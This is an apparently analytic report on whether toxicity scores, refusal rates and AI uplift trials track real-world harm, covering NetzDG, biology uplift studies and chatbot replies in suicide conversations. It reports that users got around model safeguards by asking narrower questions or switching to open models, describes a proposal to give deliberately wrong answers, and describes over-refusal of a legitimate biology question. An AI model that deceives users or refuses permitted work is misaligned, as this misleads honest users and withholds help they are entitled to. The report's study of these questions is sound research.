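The same team ran a survey experiment with 4,120 people that raises a problem for toxicity scores in general. People who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to click through to the comments. Some saw a hateful post without swearing, and others saw a post with swearing but no hate. There was suggestive evidence that people wanted more money to read posts like the hateful one than to read similar neutral posts. Swearing did not significantly change how much money they wanted, and people found the post with swearing more entertaining than a milder version. A developer could therefore lower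 a model's average toxicity score by removing swear words that few people mind, while leaving in hateful text that people do mind.

### A law that made platforms delete hate

The hiding experiments left the posts online for everyone else, whereas Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) aimed to have hateful posts removed. It applied to social media platforms with more than two million users in Germany and threatened fines of up to €50 million if they failed to delete hateful content promptly after users reported it. The law took effect in October 2017, and platforms could be fined from January 2018.

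Germany didn't introduce the law at random, so researchers needed a substitute for a control group. *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2024) uses difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group that the law should affect strongly with the change in a group that it should affect less. In an invented example, the average toxicity of far-right users' tweets falls from 0.45 to 0.41, while that of other users' tweets falls from 0.38 to 0.36. The method attributes the extra 0.02 drop among far-right users to the law.

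They applied it to 811,332 tweets containing the German word for refugee, which they scored with Perspective:

$$\text{toxicity}_{iut} = \theta\,(\text{exposed}_u \times \text{after}_t) + \phi_u + \mu_t + \psi_{iut}$$

Here i is a tweet, u is the user who wrote it and t is the day. The term φ allows for each user's usual toxicity, μ for anything that affected everyone on the same day, and ψ for random variation. The number of interest is θ, the extra change among exposed users after the law took effect.

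The main assumption, called parallel trends, is that without the law, toxicity would have changed by the same amount in both groups. Researchers can check whether toxicity followed the same trend in both groups before the law, but they can't observe how it would have changed afterwards without the law.

The estimated fall was 19% when exposed users were defined as the quarter whose earlier tweets had been most toxic, and about 5% when they were defined as followers of the Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party that campaigned against refugees. The 5% estimate is probably the better guide, because people selected for unusually toxic tweets in one period will tend to write milder ones in the next even without a law, which could account for part of the 19%. The data also contain only tweets that had not been deleted, so the fall combines the removal of hateful tweets with any change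 in what people chose to write.

### From fewer hateful posts to fewer attacks

Jiménez Durán and colleagues looked for offline effects by comparing German municipalities. They used records of 10,080 incidents against refugees, most of them damage to refugees' homes, and counted how many people in each municipality followed the AfD on Facebook. If hateful posts lead to attacks, the law should have reduced attacks more where more people had been reading them.

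Attacks fell by about one percentage point more for each additional standard deviation in a town's AfD followers per person, a measure of exposure to far-right social media.

The researchers found that attacks had followed similar trends in more and less exposed towns before the law. The result held when they adjusted for AfD votes, internet access and the number of refugees already living in a town. But the estimate is so small that a slight departure from parallel trends could produce it. Attacks had been declining since a peak in 2016, and a federal election took place in September 2017, within days of the law taking effect. If either the decline or the election would have reduced attacks by 1% more in the more exposed towns without the law, this comparison does not detect any effect of the law.

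The comparison could also understate the law's benefits, because it would not show a fall that was equal in every town. To estimate the national effect, the researchers built a "synthetic" Germany, a weighted mix of 21 other countries chosen to match Germany's hate crime figures before the law. After the law, Germany had about 250 fewer hate crimes a year than the synthetic version. This count includes crimes against groups other than refugees, and countries record hate crimes differently, so it offers only rough support for the town-level result.

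Earlier versions of the paper reached similar conclusions. Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2022) reported fewer hate crimes in towns with more far-right Facebook users. Their 2023 version estimated that toxicity among far-right users fell by 4%, close to the later estimate of 5%. Müller and Schwarz (2025), in *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation*, still describe immediate effects online and offline.

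Toxicity and attacks both fell, but this doesn't by itself validate toxicity as a surrogate for violence, because the law may have reduced attacks in a way that a toxicity score doesn't measure. The estimated effect was twice as large for attacks by several people as for attacks by one person, and a national survey found no improvement in social media users' attitudes towards refugees. Jiménez Durán and colleagues conclude that the law worked partly by making it harder for attackers to organise. A message that gives a time and a place can help a mob assemble without any rude words, and would probably get a low toxicity score.

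This matters for Müller and Schwarz's proposal that platforms use language models to soften hateful posts instead of deleting them, which would distort public debate less. Softening might also avoid some of the loneliness that hiding posts seems to cause, because friends' posts would stay visible. It would almost certainly lower toxicity scores. But if a softened post still included the meeting place for an attack, softening might not prevent the attack.

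A single law gives only one pair of effects, on toxicity and on attacks, which isn't enough to estimate a trial-level association. The law also changed several things at once, including reporting tools, deletions and the risk of having a post removed. The same study estimates that the law increased the number of people using the affected platforms by 8.1%, whereas hiding toxic posts from existing users reduced the time they spent on Facebook. Jiménez Durán and colleagues suggest that toxic posts may keep existing users on a platform longer while making it less attractive to new users.

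### Side effects of detoxifying language models

In 2021, two teams also studied the side effects of making language models less toxic. One of them, Welbl and colleagues, found in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* that fairly simple methods greatly lowered automatic toxicity scores. But the treated models became worse at predicting text about marginalised groups and text in their dialects. When the classifier still gave a treated model's output a high toxicity score, human raters often disagreed, so lowering the scores further would partly have meant avoiding harmless text.

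Xu and colleagues similarly reported, in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, that detoxification damaged models' handling of African American English, and of text that mentioned minority identities, more than their handling of English typical of white Americans. A likely cause is that classifiers treat the mention of a group as a sign of abuse, as Jigsaw's once did when it gave "I am a gay black woman" a high toxicity score. A model that learns to avoid high scores from such a classifier will also learn to avoid mentioning the group.

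These results are now mainly of historical interest because both teams studied small models that continued text, whereas developers train current chatbots to hold conversations and follow written policies. The side effect may have shrunk or taken another form, such as refusing more questions from people who mention their religion or sexuality. Developers could check by sending a model pairs of questions that differ only in the group mentioned, then comparing how often it refuses and how useful its answers are. An average toxicity score would not reveal the difference, because bland refusals get low toxicity scores.

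### What carries over to chatbots

The harm to readers' mental health probably doesn't carry over directly to chatbots. If people felt worse because they lost touch with friends and political allies, filtering a chatbot's replies shouldn't have the same effect, since those replies don't contain news of people they know. But the potential benefit is small, because chatbots are rarely abusive in ordinary use. OpenAI's grader marked only about 0.1% of GPT-5.4's replies in real use as hateful or harassing. In the control groups' feeds, 7.75% of content was toxic, though the two studies defined abuse differently.

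This makes a similar experiment with chatbots much harder. In the mental-health experiment, each percentage point of toxic content removed went with a change of about 0.019 standard deviations in symptoms. If chatbot toxicity had an effect of that strength in either direction, removing 0.1 percentage points would change symptoms by about 0.002 standard deviations. An experiment with the same precision per participant would need around 3.5 million people to have an 80% chance of detecting that change. It would make more sense to study settings where hostile chatbot replies are common, if any exist, or people whom users attack with chatbot-written text.

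Once a user posts such text, it becomes social media content, so the evidence from Germany is more relevant. A model's refusal to write it would reduce abuse only if the user didn't write something similar by hand. Most people can write an insult without help, so a chatbot may add little for a single message and more for someone who wants thousands.

No public study appears to have followed a fall in a chatbot's toxicity score through to a change in how people feel or behave. The available evidence on each link is as follows:

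| Link | Social media | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards reduce measured toxicity | Two randomised experiments and one law | Tests on language models |
| People who see less toxicity write less of it | One randomised experiment | None |
| People who see less toxicity have better mental health | One randomised experiment, which found the opposite | None |
| Removing hateful text reduces violence | One law, without random assignment | None |
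| Removing hateful text reduces distress among its targets | Not measured in these studies | None |

The last row may matter most, because protecting targets is a major reason to reduce toxicity. Studying it would mean recruiting people who already receive a lot of abuse, such as politicians or journalists, and asking them the kinds of questions the browser experiment asked readers.

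## Refusing dangerous requests: evidence from trials of AI help

Unlike an insult, instructions for a weapon hurt nobody until someone follows them, so refusing to give them prevents only the harm they would have added. Researchers can't ethically run an experiment that counts attacks, but they can test whether AI helps people with safer tasks that resemble parts of an attack. Most of these trials concern biology.

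### What a refusal can prevent

A simple product gives the expected number of attacks that a model's refusals prevent:

$$\text{attacks prevented} = N \times r \times (1 - d) \times (p_1 - p_0) \times b$$

Here N is the number of people who want to cause harm and ask the model for help, r is the share it refuses, and d is the share of those refused who get equally good help elsewhere (displacement). The chance of making the weapon is p₁ with the help and p₀ without it, and the uplift is p₁ − p₀. Finally, b is the chance that the remaining barriers, such as the police or the difficulty of buying materials, fail to stop the attack.

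Suppose that 1,000 people ask and the model refuses 90% of them. Help raises the chance of making the weapon from 2% to 6%, and the other barriers fail 10% of the time. (All these numbers are invented.) Changing only the displacement gives:

| Refused people who find equally good help elsewhere | Attacks prevented |
|---|---|
| None | 3.6 |
| 50% | 1.8 |
| 90% | 0.36 |
| All | 0 |

With 90% displacement, refusing every request would prevent 0.40 attacks instead of 0.36, so perfecting the refusal rate would make very little difference. Two of the six attacks expected without refusals would happen even if nobody had help, so refusals could not prevent them.

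The uplift in this formula is a difference, whereas Vaccaro and colleagues define it as a ratio. A ratio makes it easier to compare studies that use different scales, but it can be very large even when the danger is small. If nobody succeeds without the model, the ratio is infinite even if only one person in a million succeeds with it. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a flag for the highest level of scrutiny.

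The formula also treats its factors as independent, which they probably aren't. People skilled enough to make a weapon are probably also better at finding help elsewhere. If so, refusals prevent fewer attacks than the formula implies.

### Better answers but no more finished work

Two studies from February 2026 measured how much AI helps novices with biology. Both used models from 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and both compared people who had AI with people who had only the internet.

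In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult problems to solve on a computer. Ten, from fields such as English and philosophy, alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47 had technical backgrounds, and each worked either only with AI or only without it.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with or without AI. The main outcome was whether a participant completed three core tasks, which together represent the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The assessors didn't know who had used AI.

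| | Computer study | Laboratory trial |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks | 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks |
| Outcome | Accuracy on difficult biology problems | Completing all three core tasks |
| Internet only | About 5% | 6.6% (5 of 76 people) |
| With AI | About 17% | 5.2% (4 of 77 people) |
| Comparison | Odds ratio 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) | Risk ratio 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62), P = 0.759 |

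Novices with AI were about 3.4 times as accurate as those without it, which is a large gain. Zhang and colleagues describe them as 4.16 times as accurate, but that number is a ratio of odds. Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

AI didn't help on every task. On one benchmark, where the researchers gave participants the most important scientific paper, people with AI scored 53% and those without it scored 58%. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* avoids "uplift" as its main term partly because the word implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always support.

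### Why test answers are a poor surrogate for laboratory work

Some of the gain on the computer tasks probably came from people copying the model's answers. On two benchmarks, models working alone scored 49% and 61%, while novices who used AI scored 25% and 42%. A copied answer can earn full marks on a test, but someone still has to carry it out in a laboratory. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that every uplift study include an AI-only group to show how much the person contributed.

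Laboratory work also requires success at every stage. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, describes the chance of finishing as the product of the chances for each task. If AI raises the chance of success from 40% to 80% on one task but leaves two others at 10%, the chance of finishing all three rises only from 0.4% to 0.8%. In practice, people who succeed at one task are more likely to succeed at the next. Multiplying the internet group's success rates for the three tasks gives about 1%, but 6.6% of the group finished.

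Novices may also fail to notice when a model is wrong. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models, focusing on a planning decision in one of the core tasks that could be made at a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having decided correctly, but the notebooks showed that only 29 had used a plan that could have worked, of whom 12 succeeded.

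Of the 29 people who chose a workable plan, 12 (41%) succeeded, which suggests that bad advice from the models was an important obstacle, as well as poor manual skill. If 56 people had followed a good plan and only 12 had succeeded, poor manual skill would seem to be the main obstacle. However, the people who chose a workable plan were probably more capable than the rest, so better advice might not have raised everyone else's success rate to 41%.

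Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which also suggests that text had limits. People who used AI more did no better on the one task where Hong and colleagues could analyse the amount of use.

The two studies differ in their participants, tasks and outcomes, so their effects don't form a proper pair for estimating a trial-level association. A better test would also give the written questions to the participants in the laboratory trial. Researchers could then see whether AI's effect on participants' answers predicted its effect on their laboratory work.

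Amazon's researchers found a similar gap between the quality of a model's instructions and the help it gave. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), they asked 527 non-experts to plan imaginary attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Some had an unreleased model and others had only public tools. Experts rated the plans without knowing which participants had the model.

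The experts rated the model's instructions expert-level in 69% of the chemical plans made with its help and 68% of the radiological ones, but only the radiological plans met the study's standard for material uplift. A safety test based only on the text would have scored the two dangers almost equally. Nobody carried out the plans, so even this measure of uplift is a surrogate for what people could do.

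### What the null result rules out

Hong and colleagues planned their trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. Just nine people did, and two more successes in the AI group would have raised its completion rate to 7.8%, above the internet group's. The trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

A result that is not statistically significant is therefore weak evidence of safety. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence testing, in which researchers decide beforehand how large an effect would matter and then check whether the data exclude it. Their example of an effect that would matter is a ratio of 5. The laboratory trial's interval ends at 2.62, so it excludes a fivefold increase for these people, models and tasks. It doesn't exclude a rise from 6.6% to about 17%, so refusals could still prevent a large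 increase.

Other results from the trial tentatively suggest a modest benefit. The AI group had higher success rates on four of five tasks. Hong and colleagues also combined all the tasks in a Bayesian model and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. They chose this analysis after the low completion rates had become apparent, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

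The trial may also understate what current models can do. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, and cope better with badly written questions. Users may also have become better at working with models. Righetti, who helped lead the trial, writes in a post for the AI evaluation organisation METR that 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although models can use images to diagnose problems.

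### What forecasters expected

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results before they were known. The group included virologists, biosecurity experts and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions.

| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
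| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were the furthest off, though there were only 17 virologists. They may have forgotten how hard the work is for beginners. The errors in these forecasts are a reason not to rely on expert judgement alone to estimate how much harm a refusal prevents.

Parry and colleagues also asked about a harm outcome, the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. Among the 65 people who answered both surveys, the median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after they learned the results. When forecasters were asked to imagine repeats of the trial with newer models, their median estimate was 0.3% if only 5% of people with AI finished, and 0.7% if 25% did while the internet group stayed at 5%.

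The forecasters thought that a fivefold uplift in the laboratory would be associated with roughly twice the risk of a catastrophe. This is one of the few attempts to quantify the link between uplift and harm, but it is a summary of opinions, and no record of outbreaks exists that could test it.

The forecasters expected 7% of the AI group to finish if the trial were actually repeated in 2026. No public trial appears to have repeated the laboratory experiment with 2026 models. The 7% forecast offers little reassurance, because most of the forecasters did poorly the first time and the models have improved so much since.

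### Novices or experts?

Researchers disagree about whose uplift matters most. Zhang and colleagues worry about novices, because AI could give many more people the knowledge to attempt an attack. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that inexperience offers little protection, since the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. Most participants in the laboratory trial failed even with equipment and materials provided, which is some evidence against this argument.

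The reason to worry about experts is that they start much closer to success. They can ask precise questions and recognise bad advice, and they already have the practical skills that are hard to learn from text. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, notes that uplift may depend on how much a user already knows. Righetti considers trials with teams of experts essential but much harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at original research is difficult to define.

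A group with a larger relative increase in success can still add fewer successes. Suppose AI raises the chance of success fivefold for 10,000 novices, from 0.01% to 0.05%, and by half for 100 experts, from 10% to 15%. The novices would achieve four extra successes and the experts five. Which group matters more depends on how many people in each would want to cause harm, which uplift trials can't measure.

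Most experts who ask about dangerous biology have legitimate reasons, so refusing all of them would obstruct a lot of good research to stop very few attackers. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, built a set of 542 test prompts called BioTIER with this in mind. The prompts fall into three tiers, according to SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026): topics that models should restrict, risky topics that should be open to verified researchers, and biology that should be open to everyone. A single refusal rate can't show whether a model treats each tier appropriately.

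### Safeguards that few people noticed

The models in the computer study had safeguards, but 89.6% of the participants who used AI did not indicate any difficulty getting past them. Scale AI, one of the organisations behind the study, describes this as nearly 90% "indicating no meaningful barriers".

Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests asking what any safety evaluation measured and which claims that supports. In this case, the researchers used language models and other software to search participants' written comments for signs of difficulty. Someone who was never refused counts the same as someone who easily got round a refusal, so the figure is not the share of refusals that people overcame. The percentages also all fit a total of 77 people, but the paper lists only 57 participants, so the analysis may have counted some people more than once.

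Even so, the result is a problem for refusal rates measured on blunt prompts, such as outright requests for help making a biological weapon. Someone working through a real project asks dozens of narrower questions, many of which a student might also ask. A model could refuse 99% of the blunt requests and still answer most of the narrower ones, in which case its refusal rate would be weak evidence about r in the formula.

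Zhang and colleagues argue that determined users also learn from a refusal that they should look elsewhere, and that plausible but wrong answers might deter them better. The laboratory trial happens to lend this some support, since bad advice seems to have held people back. But false answers would also mislead honest researchers, and some could be dangerous. Scorers that look only for refusals would count false answers as safeguard failures.

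### Where refused users can go

Some refused users can get help from another model within minutes. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a post by a biology researcher, describes a legitimate question about a technique used in testing patients' samples for infections. Claude Opus 5.5 refused it on biosecurity grounds, but four leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, answered it. An expert colleague scored the best of these answers at 85%, compared with 75% for an answer from the older Claude Opus 5. One of the 85% answers took three and a half minutes and cost five cents.

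This was one harmless question, and the only grader had also written it. It shows that over-refusal can send an honest user to a competitor, but not that open models help equally well with the most dangerous requests. If they do, d is close to 1 for anyone who knows about them. The value of one company's refusals therefore depends partly on what other companies release, and it can fall even if the company's own refusal rate stays the same.

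Refusals can also change while a model is in use, with SecureBio finding that the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days. In early November 2026, one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of harmless BioTIER prompts to answering about 57%. A trial of that model in October would have tested a noticeably different safeguard from the one in use a month later.

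### The comparison nobody has made

To find out what refusals prevent, researchers would need to randomly assign people to the same model with its safeguards on or off. No public trial appears to have done this. In the laboratory trial, the models' safety classifiers were off for everyone who had AI, so the trial measured the uplift from AI without those classifiers but not how much of it safeguards would prevent.

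Amazon's study comes closest. After finding material uplift for radiological attacks, the company trained the model on examples of the problem and updated its content filter. Gupta and colleagues report that the revised model no longer exceeded their thresholds. But they compared results before and after the changes, without random assignment between the two versions. They retested the model because it had scored badly, so some improvement was likely by chance.

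Their standard was also hard to meet, because a difference had to be at least 10% of the rating scale and statistically significant after a strict correction for multiple tests, both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they revised one. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that such corrections can hide real risks, and that in safety research missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm. A difference that fell below these thresholds doesn't show that the uplift had disappeared.

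The necessary design is feasible. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned people to use one of two Claude models on the same programming task. People using the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The same design could compare one model with and without its safeguards on harmless tasks that trigger those safeguards.

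A laboratory version would have to be large. If 10% of people finished without safeguards and 5% with them, a trial would need about 430 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The 2025 trial had about 76 in each group and cost $1.9 million, though Righetti says most of the cost was fixed. It took a team of four more than a year to prepare and run, and four new frontier models were released while the experiment was running.

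Vaccaro and colleagues propose saving time by fitting a regression to earlier trials and using it to predict a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores. Benchmark scores would then be a surrogate for uplift, which is itself a surrogate for harm. Fitting the regression would require many more trials than anyone has run.

A trial of safeguards would also need to let participants use other models. Hong and colleagues blocked all models except those from three companies, which was sensible for measuring what AI adds. In a test of refusals, the same restriction would keep participants from switching to other models when refused, making the safeguard look more protective than it is.

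## Refusing in conversations about suicide: what is and is not known

When a model refuses to help with a weapon, the refusal may have no effect. In a conversation about suicide, a refusal is meant to protect the user but may leave them worse off. A higher refusal rate in these conversations could therefore accompany either less harm or more.

### How a refusal could protect or harm

A refusal can protect people by withholding information they could use to hurt themselves. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse requests for suicide or self-harm instructions, steer towards safer responses and show local crisis services. As with weapons, the benefit depends partly on whether people find the information elsewhere. But even a short delay may help, because some suicidal impulses pass.

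A refusal can also cut off someone who needs to talk. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues cite evidence that clinicians who ask patients about suicide don't give them the idea and may reduce their suicidal thoughts. They also cite a review of nearly 50 years of research, in which treatments that dealt with suicide directly worked more consistently than those that avoided the subject. Someone who confides in a chatbot and gets a refusal may feel stigmatised and stop looking for help. Most of this evidence comes from care given by people, so it makes it plausible that chatbot refusals cause this harm but doesn't show that they do.

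As with the invented models B and C, the overall effect depends on which requests a model refuses. Refusing more often could reduce self-harm if most of the people refused wanted dangerous information, but could increase it if most wanted support. Nobody appears to have measured either effect.

A model can also refuse to give dangerous details but continue the conversation, which might avoid most of the harm. A refusal rate may not distinguish this from a curt refusal.

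### Which questions chatbots answer

In a study published in August 2025, Ryan McBain of the research organisation RAND and his colleagues tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on 30 questions about suicide. Thirteen clinicians rated how risky it would be to answer each question, and the researchers sorted the questions into five levels of risk, from very low to very high. They asked each chatbot every question 100 times and recorded whether each of the 9,000 answers was direct. They ran the test in October 2024, on models that are now very old.

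ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not directly answer any questions in the highest risk category. ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very-low-risk questions, such as requests for statistics. At the levels in between, the responses matched the level of risk much less well. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Answered 'High Risk' Questions About Suicide, New Study Finds* reports that ChatGPT directly answered 78% of high-risk questions and 73% of low-risk ones. ChatGPT tended not to directly answer questions about getting help, including a low-risk one about good online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts. Gemini was less likely to answer at any level.

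A single refusal rate would be misleading here because refusing a high-risk question may protect the user, while refusing to name a source of help probably doesn't. In the Harvard Gazette interview *How close are we to having chatbots officially offer counseling?*, McBain said that when someone reports suicidal thoughts and asks for advice, a chatbot should acknowledge the difficulty and give a hotline number. He thought it would be wrong for the chatbot to reply that it can't engage.

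Other studies of older models found similar problems. The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* covers four studies that compared chatbots with clinical standards. It reports that the chatbots performed adequately when risk was very low or very high, but consistently failed in between. In one of the four studies, GPT-4o recommended hospital for every veteran described to it, regardless of urgency.

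Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, put McBain's 30 questions to three later OpenAI models. These are the shares of direct answers, with the 2024 results for comparison:

| Risk of answering | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Low | 73% | 89% to 93% | 89% to 93% | 89% to 93% |
| High | 78% | 34% | 79% | 56% |
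| Very high | 0% | 0% | 14% | 0.2% |

The newer models were more willing to answer low-risk questions, but how often they answered high-risk ones rose and fell between releases. The 14% for GPT-5.1 came almost entirely from one question. The high-risk group had only five questions and the very-high-risk group had six, so one badly handled question can change the result a lot.

Stamatis and colleagues also tested Ash, a mental health support chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where four of the six researchers work. Ash never directly answered a high-risk question, but it also directly answered only 5% of the very-low-risk ones. The researchers consider Ash better calibrated to risk than the general models. Its results look more like a general reluctance to answer directly, since it directly answered medium-risk questions more often (18%) than very-low-risk ones.

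McBain's study and this repeat of it measured text. Neither recorded what a person did after reading an answer.

### What happens later in a conversation

People often reveal suicidal thoughts gradually, so Judd and colleagues tested whole conversations. They recruited 43 mental health professionals and trainees to play five fictional clients, each of whom disclosed seven risk factors, such as hopelessness or a previous suicide attempt, one at a time and in a different order. The clinicians then judged 829 replies from OLMo-2-32b, an open model from 2025, against five criteria: whether the reply recognised the risk, showed empathy, encouraged the user to seek support, named a specific service and invited the user to keep talking.

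Only 14% of the replies invited the user to continue, and these became rarer as the user disclosed more. By the seventh message, an invitation was about a sixth as likely as after the first. The model still nearly always expressed empathy, and it became more likely to acknowledge the risk as the conversation went on.

This study, too, measured text, as judged by clinicians, and Judd and colleagues say it can't directly address the effects on users. It covered only one model and five orderings of the risk factors.

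The most recent evidence comes from *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026), a study of 2,550 scripted conversations run in September 2026 with 17 chatbots from eight companies. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, turned down every suggestion of outside help, up to ten times, and then changed the subject to medieval history.

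The chatbots recommended outside help in the first reply in 99.7% of conversations, so a test that stopped there would have given all of them nearly perfect scores. They differed widely once the user declined. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending help as soon as the user declined it, while Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending it through an average of 9.94 of the user's ten attempts to decline. In all five pairs of old and new versions, the newer version stopped sooner.

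The Claude models rarely repeated the recommendation to seek outside help, but they asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply while the user was declining help. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept repeating the recommendation but asked about safety in only 0.7% of replies once the user had changed the subject. It isn't clear which behaviour is better. Chatbots that stopped recommending outside help sooner also tended to present themselves as the user's source of support, which could comfort a lonely person or discourage them from contacting anyone else. The chatbots urged outside help in 8,818 replies but asked what was stopping the user from seeking it in only 2% of them, although suicide prevention courses for the public teach people to work through such obstacles.

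Nepal and colleagues measured text, using a language model as the main judge and a simulated user with no history or personality. They state that nobody has tested which kind of follow-up best supports help-seeking.

Referral to a crisis service is also a surrogate measure of reduced harm. Nepal and colleagues cite research showing that only a minority of people who see a crisis line's details while searching online about suicide then call it. Programmes that encourage people to seek help have improved attitudes but have not, on average, changed behaviour. Since January 2026, California has required companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services, but companies can comply without knowing how many users follow the advice.

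A referral can also be missing from a conversation that went well. Stamatis and colleagues audited 20,000 real conversations with Ash, and clinicians confirmed three about self-injury in which it had offered no crisis resources. In one of the three, the user left feedback that the urge to self-harm had gone away after the conversation. One person's comment doesn't show that Ash prevented an injury, but scoring the conversation only by whether Ash offered crisis resources would have missed the improvement the user reported.

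### How refusals feel to users

In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 people who use chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed 16 of them. Respondents rated refusals in described scenarios on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. Professionals' ratings averaged 4.07 and users' averaged 3.64, both close to the midpoint, but respondents within each group disagreed widely.

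Some users described refusals as shaming or as a sudden loss of support. One said that when ChatGPT would no longer talk, it felt like "losing a friend". He later decided ChatGPT had been right to tell him to seek help, and noted that he lived ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre. Another user avoided the US crisis line because they worried about privacy and police visits. A third switched to Gemini after ChatGPT refused, an example of displacement.

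The professionals mostly supported referring people to human care, because they thought a chatbot's replies were too unpredictable in a crisis. But one said just giving a crisis number could make people feel as if "the AI is hanging up on them".

These findings are perceptions rather than clinical outcomes. Even the ratings of long-term effects were opinions about scenarios, since nobody followed the people in them. Tang and colleagues took most of the scenarios from news reports and online discussions, where bad experiences are more likely to appear, and many of the refusals had nothing to do with suicide. Still, the man who changed his mind shows why timing matters in a study of outcomes, because a survey on the day of the refusal would have recorded harm, while one some months later might have recorded a benefit.

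One response to such complaints is to make refusals kinder. For *PSYCHOSAFE*, Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026) wrote a system prompt that tells a model to acknowledge the person's feelings, suggest a coping step and name a service. A model judge scored the resulting refusals 28% higher than those from a basic prompt. Some of this gain is almost automatic, because the scoring criteria included several of the features that the prompt asked for. When the researchers trained the behaviour into the model instead, the model refused and referred users to services almost every time, but its replies became less relevant to what the user had said.

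### What OpenAI's figures measure

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week have a conversation with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. In February 2026, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put the number of weekly users at more than 900 million. If the share was still 0.15%, about 1.35 million people were having such conversations each week. OpenAI warns that these conversations are hard to detect and that small changes in method can alter the estimate a lot.

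OpenAI also reported large improvements after it updated ChatGPT's default model in October 2025. The last two rows come from OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025):

| Reported change | Compared with | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| 65% fewer undesired replies in real use (estimate) | ChatGPT before the update and other new safeguards | OpenAI's guide to desired behaviour |
| 52% fewer undesired replies in difficult conversations | GPT-4o, an older model | Clinicians' ratings of 630 replies |
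| Desired behaviour up from 77% to 91% in difficult conversations | The August version of GPT-5 | Automated grader using OpenAI's guide |
| Acceptable replies up from 87.4% to 93.3% where users express intent to self-harm | The August version of GPT-5 | Automated grader using OpenAI's policies |
| Acceptable replies up from 80.5% to 89.0% where users ask for instructions | The August version of GPT-5 | Automated grader using OpenAI's policies |

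The last three rows compare the same two models, yet the failure rate fell by 61%, 47% and 44%. These tests again use deliberately difficult cases. The estimated 65% fall is for real use, but OpenAI gave no rate before or after the change, so readers can't tell how many bad replies the change prevented.

Clinicians' ratings are the most independent of these standards, but the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. If half the replies were undesirable, two people guessing at random would agree 50% of the time.

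OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that "safe-response performance" in suicide and self-harm cases improved by 50% in long conversations and by 39% when signs of risk were spread over several conversations. It doesn't give the starting rates, so readers can't tell how much failures fell. A 50% improvement could mean that safe responses rose from 40% to 60%, which would cut failures by a third, or from 60% to 90%, which would cut them by three quarters.

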